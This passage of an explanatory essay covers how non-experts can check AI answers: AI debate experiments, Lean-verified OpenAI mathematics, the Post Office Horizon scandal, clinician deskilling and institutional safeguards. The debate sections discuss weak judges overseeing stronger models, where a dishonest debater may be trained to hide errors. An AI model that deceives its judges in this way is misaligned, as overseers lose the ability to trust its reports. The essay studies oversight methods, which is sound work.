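In the early experiments that favoured debate, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, and 74% of the time after *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. When Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

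In both experiments, debaters could quote from the story, and the software marked genuine quotations as verified. This gave the judge some evidence that they could check and neither side could fake. The heart patient would have no such guarantee that the sentence about the trial was real. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models as judges. On tasks with no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, according to the summary in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

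Consultancy is also a weak baseline to compare debate against, because the adviser is wrong half the time by design. Most people ask a chatbot that is right more often than that, and they could simply believe it. Recchia and colleagues made this fairer comparison, using a model that was right 75% of the time. Before questioning the model, half of their participants read one argument for each of the two possible answers, which amounts to a single-turn debate.

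Participants who had read arguments for both sides finished with 73% right and the others with 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the 75% they would have got by accepting the model's answers. On average, talking with the model multiplied the odds that people who had read both sides gave its answer by about 3, compared with about 5 for the others. They were also right more often than the others when the model was wrong. Reading both sides seems to have reduced their trust in the model in general, which helped when it was wrong and did little when it was right.

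#### Debates without a hidden text

Two more recent experiments are closer to the patient's position. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people who already held beliefs about COVID-19 judge debates on factual claims about it. These judges were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for language models instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

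Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life", and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements on each. Roughly half of the human judges began with a mistaken view of the general topic. Each judge picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each. There was no hidden text, and nobody verified quotations.

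| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy with a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant. However, the debate group had started below 50%, so random guessing would also have improved its score on average. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 after, and random guessing would produce at least 53 right answers about one time in eleven. The evidence is stronger when Carro and colleagues include people who read a debate before discussing it in groups, since 61.3% of the combined sample were right after reading. Debate appears to have taught people something, but an adviser who is right 61% of the time would not usually be considered reliable.

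The judges' confidence was more useful. Among those who were at least 75% confident after the debate, 74% were right. A judge who is still unsure afterward could therefore take that as a reason to withhold belief. Combining several people's votes also helped. When Carro and colleagues gave more weight to confident judges, the share of correct group decisions rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement.

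Having another model judge the debates for a patient who has no time to read them worked less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most of the other models barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. When several copies of the same model discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. The opposite happened in panels of different models.

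Nobody had trained the debaters in this experiment to win. Training could make the honest side better at exposing errors, or the dishonest side better at hiding them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Joshua Engels and colleagues comparing several ways of overseeing a stronger system. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the gap grew. The patient's case is therefore hard, because he knows little and the debaters may know a great deal.

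### Answers that come with a mechanical check

In mathematics, a novice can sometimes have a computer check a proof instead of judging the argument themselves. People, and now AI systems, can write proofs in a programming language called Lean. Every step must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier results, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. The person who runs the check does not need to understand the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

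There are a few ways to cheat in a Lean proof, but anyone who knows Lean can look for them. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of famous problems written in Lean, accepts a solution only if it relies on just three standard axioms and contains no "sorry", the word Lean uses for a missing step. The research organisation Epoch AI requires formal proofs for a benchmark of open problems because they make the verdict on a solution definitive.

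OpenAI's recent releases show how much difference a check like this can make. In August 2026, the company published ten results, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Only about 42% of the main results in the October release had a formal proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

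A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on, as Infobae explains in *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The company revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found that only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He is concerned about the results that Lean has not checked, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

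Without a formal proof, even experts had trouble with some of these papers. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. When the article's author asked ChatGPT about the release, its reply described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". A layperson would then have a claimed proof from one OpenAI model, a dismissal of it from another, and no way to choose between them. A formal proof would settle the matter, at least for the statement it proves.

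#### Has the computer proved what people meant?

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people take it to mean. The twin prime conjecture, for instance, is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. If someone left out "infinitely many" and formalized only the claim that such a pair exists, the numbers 3 and 5 would prove it. Lean would rightly accept the proof, and someone could carelessly announce that a computer had verified the conjecture.

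Real translations involve subtler choices. The Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. In the official version, time starts at zero. A rate of change at that moment would normally depend partly on what happened just before it, so Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* uses a definition that does not depend on earlier times. This choice seems harmless, but a novice could not tell it from one that makes the problem easy. Experts also leave some translations unfinished. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* marks its statements of two other prize problems, the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem, as incomplete and not valid targets.

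In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof, with a Lean version, that a smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity (a point where the solution stops being smooth) in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI says this establishes two of the statements in the official Navier-Stokes problem, but it does not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* identifies the outside force as the central difficulty. Lean can't explain whether the result bears on fluids without such a force, so someone who wanted to know would need to ask a specialist.

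Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the proof's Lean code did not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

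Mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is correct, but few people have learned much from it. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). A formal check can justify believing a theorem without explaining why it is true. That is enough for a novice, but it frustrates experts who want the explanation.

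A developer can also ask people to wait for the evidence behind a claim. In late October, OpenAI said that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, but the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered it. Until outsiders can examine the proof, they depend on the committee and the company much as Hardwig's layman depends on his doctor.

Mechanical checks work only for questions that someone can state exactly. Programmers can prove that software meets a written specification, although they still have to judge whether the specification is right. Nobody can define a healthy heart in a formal proof language such as Lean and then prove from a patient's electrocardiogram that his heart is healthy.

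### What the novice still has to trust

The remedies can be ranked by how much the novice must take on trust, from least to most. He should not necessarily try them in that order. A formal proof ranks first but is no use to the heart patient. Asking again takes him only a minute, although it ranks near the end.

1. **A machine-checked proof.** He need not trust the system that wrote it. He relies on the checking program, which other people can test and run for themselves, and on whoever confirmed that the formal statement says what was meant.
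2. **Looking up the exoteric parts.** He relies on the court records or library he consults. For everything he could not look up, he is still relying on the system.
3. **Debate.** He must trust that the two systems are evenly matched, that the facts they cite are real, and that true answers are easier to defend in front of someone like him. So far, the evidence for the last of these is modest when nobody verifies the facts.
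4. **Answering first.** Where he knows something about the subject, he can rely partly on himself. Where he doesn't, he is trusting the system as much as before.
5. **Stated uncertainty.** He has to believe that the developer has made the system's doubts match its mistakes, which only someone with many checked answers could confirm.
6. **Asking again.** A changed answer gives him a reason to stop and check. If the answer stays the same, he is trusting the same source for the same claim.
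7. **An explanation he cannot check.** He now has to trust the system about its reasons as well as its conclusion.

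## What changes when experts and institutions defer to the same few systems?

A heart patient can check only a little of a chatbot's answer, so he depends on specialists and institutions to find the mistakes he can't. They can do this only if they have a way to reach the right answer when the system is wrong. In the British Post Office scandal, investigators, prosecutors and courts all relied on one accounting program, and they did not believe the people who had evidence against it.

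### The Horizon case

The Post Office began installing a program called Horizon in its branches in about September 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran branches under contract, had to cover any losses it showed. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, already knew that Horizon could show losses that had never happened. It also found that some Post Office staff, including senior ones, knew this or should have known. Yet the Post Office maintained that the data was always accurate.

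Between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, the Post Office itself prosecuted sub-postmasters and other branch workers in England and Wales, using Horizon's figures as evidence that money was missing. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases, some of them later. Courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 people across the UK, according to Payne's *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (2025). Thousands more were held responsible for losses that did not exist, and the inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result. An Act of 24 May 2024 quashed the convictions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). By 30 September 2026, the redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress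 for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

Although sub-postmasters were novices about Horizon's code, they knew their own tills. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village post office in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions. The Post Office charged her with theft even though its own investigator had reported finding no evidence of it, then dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting. Even Grundmann's version of preemption would not have required her to believe Horizon, because she had evidence that its makers lacked.

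The Post Office and its supplier therefore had several kinds of evidence that something was wrong:

- Fujitsu employees had seen the software produce false data.
- Sub-postmasters had watched figures change for no reason they could find.
- In cases like Hamilton's, investigators could not find any sign of stolen money.
- Complaints began almost as soon as the rollout, and continued for as long as both of the first two versions were in use.

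In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its chair, Nigel Railton, admits that the organisation did not listen to postmasters.

### Why the complaints counted for more together

An investigator who heard one such complaint had some reason to doubt it, because a thief might also blame the software. Suppose he starts out 99% sure that Horizon never reports a false shortfall, and that a complaint is twice as likely if Horizon is faulty. One complaint raises the probability of a fault from 1% to about 2%. Ten independent complaints multiply the odds of a fault by 1,024, which raises the probability to about 91%, and twenty raise it above 99.9%.

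In the early years, most sub-postmasters did not know about one another, and many later recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem. This made their complaints stronger evidence when taken together, because they were unlikely to have copied an excuse from one another. But it also meant that hardly anyone except the Post Office and Fujitsu could put the complaints together.

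A fault somewhere in Horizon took away the main reason for being sure that any particular sub-postmaster's shortfall was real. This did not prove her innocent, but a criminal court has to be sure before it convicts. The convictions were poor evidence that Horizon worked, however many there were, because courts had generally assumed that it worked in order to convict.

Sub-postmasters formed a campaign group in 2009, and about 555 of them later sued the Post Office together. In 2019, the judge accepted their main arguments. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, which later examined who had known what, says it sat for 226 days and heard 298 witnesses.

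### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until about the time of Horizon's rollout, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required whoever relied on computer evidence to prove that the machine was working properly. Computer Weekly reports that the present rule followed a recommendation by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform.

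Most computers work properly most of the time, but the presumption can still mislead courts because they don't see a random sample of what computers produce. Suppose Horizon processes 10,000 monthly accounts and wrongly shows a shortfall in 10 of them, while theft or carelessness causes a real shortfall in another 10. Its figures are right in 99.9% of accounts, yet half of the shortfalls that reach an investigator are false.

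A defendant may rebut the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that she is unlikely to get the evidence she needs without access to the system. In the Horizon cases, the prosecutor controlled that access. If prosecutors had obeyed their existing legal duty to hand over material that could help the defence, many of the convictions might have been prevented without any change to the presumption. But a defendant cannot easily tell that a fault report is missing if she does not know it exists.

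On 10 March 2026, the House of Lords debated Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment to abolish the presumption and admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Courts would not have had to test every routine printout. She withdrew the amendment after the minister indicated a preference for changing the Criminal Procedure Rules instead (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister about stricter rules abroad. In Germany, for instance, systems must pass formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output. He said that criminal justice in those countries had not stopped functioning.

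The withdrawal left the presumption in place. The government's call for evidence on the subject had closed on 15 April 2025, according to Parallel Parliament, and in September 2026 the Ministry of Justice still listed no outcome. Meanwhile, the first appeal over Capture, an earlier Post Office program, was going to the Court of Appeal. Lord Beamish complained that the Post Office was opposing it, according to Parallel Parliament.

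Software may soon affect how evidence is handed over, too. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* describes plans for police to use AI to sort and summarise digital material, with the aim of extending the tools to all forces in 2027. There is a strong argument for this, because the average fraud case contains over four million documents. But a defendant who wants to challenge one program's output could then depend on a second program to find the documents she needs. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* notes that even prosecutors may be unable to learn how such a program was designed, because its developers can treat the design as a trade secret.

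### When the expert gets out of practice

In the Horizon case, people inside Fujitsu still knew how to find faults, but long reliance on a system might leave fewer people who can. A Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), looked for such a loss of skill among 19 experienced doctors at four centres. In late 2021, the centres began using an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel.

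The main comparison covered only examinations the doctors did without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, when they used the system for only some patients, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

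The doctors may have come to rely on the marks on the screen and searched less carefully without them. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in about 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. If the loss of unaided skill had been the only change, the doctors should have found adenomas with AI at least as often as they had in the earlier examinations. A firmer test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the system for several months, then compare how well both groups do without it.

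A newer experiment did assign people at random, but it tested whether they gained a skill, not whether they lost one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Half could use an AI assistant, which did not make them significantly faster. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group averaged 67%. One session cannot show what happens over a career. But a profession's future experts come from its beginners, so it could lose a skill that beginners fail to learn, even if no current expert forgets it.

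### When the second opinion repeats the first

Even a specialist who has lost no skill may be a poor check on a system if she follows it. Suppose 1,000 patients have a dangerous heart rhythm. A cardiologist working alone misses 10% of them, and a program misses 5%. Assume that their mistakes are independent, which is optimistic, and that anyone flagged by either gets a conclusive further test.

| First opinion | Second opinion | Patients missed |
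|---|---|---|
| Doctor working alone | None | 100 |
| Doctor who follows the program | None | 50 |
| Doctor working alone | Another doctor working alone | 10 |
| Doctor who follows the program | Another doctor who follows it | 50 |
| Doctor who follows the program | Doctor working alone | 5 |

Switching to the program halves the misses for patients who see only one doctor, but multiplies them by five for patients who see two doctors who both follow it. Those two doctors are bound to agree, because they are repeating the same program's answer. The patient can't tell, and may suppose that each doctor has examined the tracing for herself.

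The best arrangement in the table combines the program with a doctor who does not look at its answer first. This holds even if she is out of practice and now misses 20% of patients on her own, because the two together still miss only 10 in 1,000. An institution can therefore gain from independent specialists who are no better than the system, as long as they make different mistakes.

### Tests and training text

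Shared reliance can also hide a system's mistakes from the people who test it. To measure a program's accuracy, someone has to supply the right answers, which in medicine are often specialists' opinions. Suppose a program misreads 50 tracings in 1,000, and the specialists who supply the answers consult it and accept 30 of those mistakes. The test will record only 20 errors, so the program will seem 98% accurate when it is 95% accurate. The 30 missed errors will be the ones that specialists find hardest to spot.

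Something similar can happen when developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that models get worse when this is done repeatedly, and that rare material tends to disappear first. For example, if one text in 100 mentions a rare side effect, there is a 37% chance that 100 randomly generated texts will all omit it. If they do, a model trained only on those texts cannot learn about the side effect.

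Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse depends on discarding the original data. When they added generated text to the human text instead of replacing it, the models did not collapse. Since developers can keep the older text, the steady decline in Shumailov and colleagues' experiments is a poor forecast for real models. The risk is greater for newer subjects, because there may never have been much human writing about them to keep.

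Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, review the evidence for three ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs: persuasion and manipulation, *cognitive offloading* (handing mental work to a tool), and feedback loops in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output. They think feedback loops already make ideas more alike and may later split people into groups that share less and less. They describe cognitive decline as a risk of offloading, and think the three mechanisms "likely" amplify one another.

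Experiments can measure the first of these effects fairly directly. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that readers rated short stories more highly when the writers could get ideas from a language model, but the stories also resembled one another more. The claim that several such effects add up to a general decline is much harder to test and closer to conjecture. Yang and colleagues also think AI could greatly improve how people reason together, though they do not expect this to happen by default.

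### When shared reliance helps

Breast screening in Sweden shows that having fewer independent readers does not always mean more mistakes. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In a trial called MASAI, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either this procedure or one in which a program first rated the risk. Two radiologists then read only the riskiest images, and one radiologist read each of the others with the program's help.

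The radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the second group, yet they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the first. The extra cancers might have been harmless, so the researchers also counted *interval cancers*, which come to light between screenings and include some that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it, which was enough to show that the new procedure was not meaningfully worse. For most images, the program seems to have added more than the second radiologist did. A radiologist still read every image, and the trial cannot show how well those radiologists will read after ten years of working this way.

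Where specialists are scarce, a shared system may give clinicians a second opinion they would otherwise lack. In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues reported on 39,849 visits to clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a program that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits judged that clinicians with the program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study, in which OpenAI took part and whose program used an OpenAI model, did not find a significant difference in how patients fared. But the clinicians triggered fewer serious warnings as the study went on, which suggests that they were learning. They kept exercising their own judgment because the program commented after they had made their decisions.

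### What institutions could do

One proposal is to make experts disclose when they have used an AI system. The heart patient could then ask his second cardiologist to read the tracing before she looks at the program's result. But voluntary disclosure is unlikely to work well. Across 13 experiments, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) found that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not mention it. An honest doctor would therefore lose patients to a doctor who said nothing. A rule that applied to everyone would remove some of this disadvantage, but it would still be unclear whether patients make better use of what they learn.

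Probable Futures, an academic research project, goes further and would require prosecutors and software developers to prove in court that a system is reliable. The work would then fall to the people with access to the code. It would also cost money in every contested case. That expense is a reason to prefer a version like Baroness Chakrabarti's, which exempts evidence nobody has grounds to challenge.

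Another proposal is for experts to keep practising without the system. Evidence from aviation suggests that the kind of practice matters. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were or recognising a failed instrument. Occasional sessions without the system might therefore preserve a doctor's hand movements but not her judgement. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, so if they did lose skill, that much practice was not enough to prevent it.

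There is better evidence for using independent auditors. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed a program from Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported that the program rated a patient with sepsis as higher-risk than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. When Andrew Wong and colleagues checked it on patients at the University of Michigan in 2021, the figure was 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Each hospital could have taken the others' use of the program as a sign that someone had tested it properly.

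An auditor also needs protection from whoever pays for the audit. In 2012, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to examine Horizon. Their July 2013 interim report described defects that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office stopped its own prosecutions that autumn, but it kept defending Horizon and ended the accountants' work in 2015.

Finally, someone other than the system's owner could collect complaints. Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA without going through their airlines. Many people never send a report, so such reports are a poor measure of how often a fault occurs. But they can still show a person with an odd reading that others have seen it too, which the sub-postmasters took years to find out.
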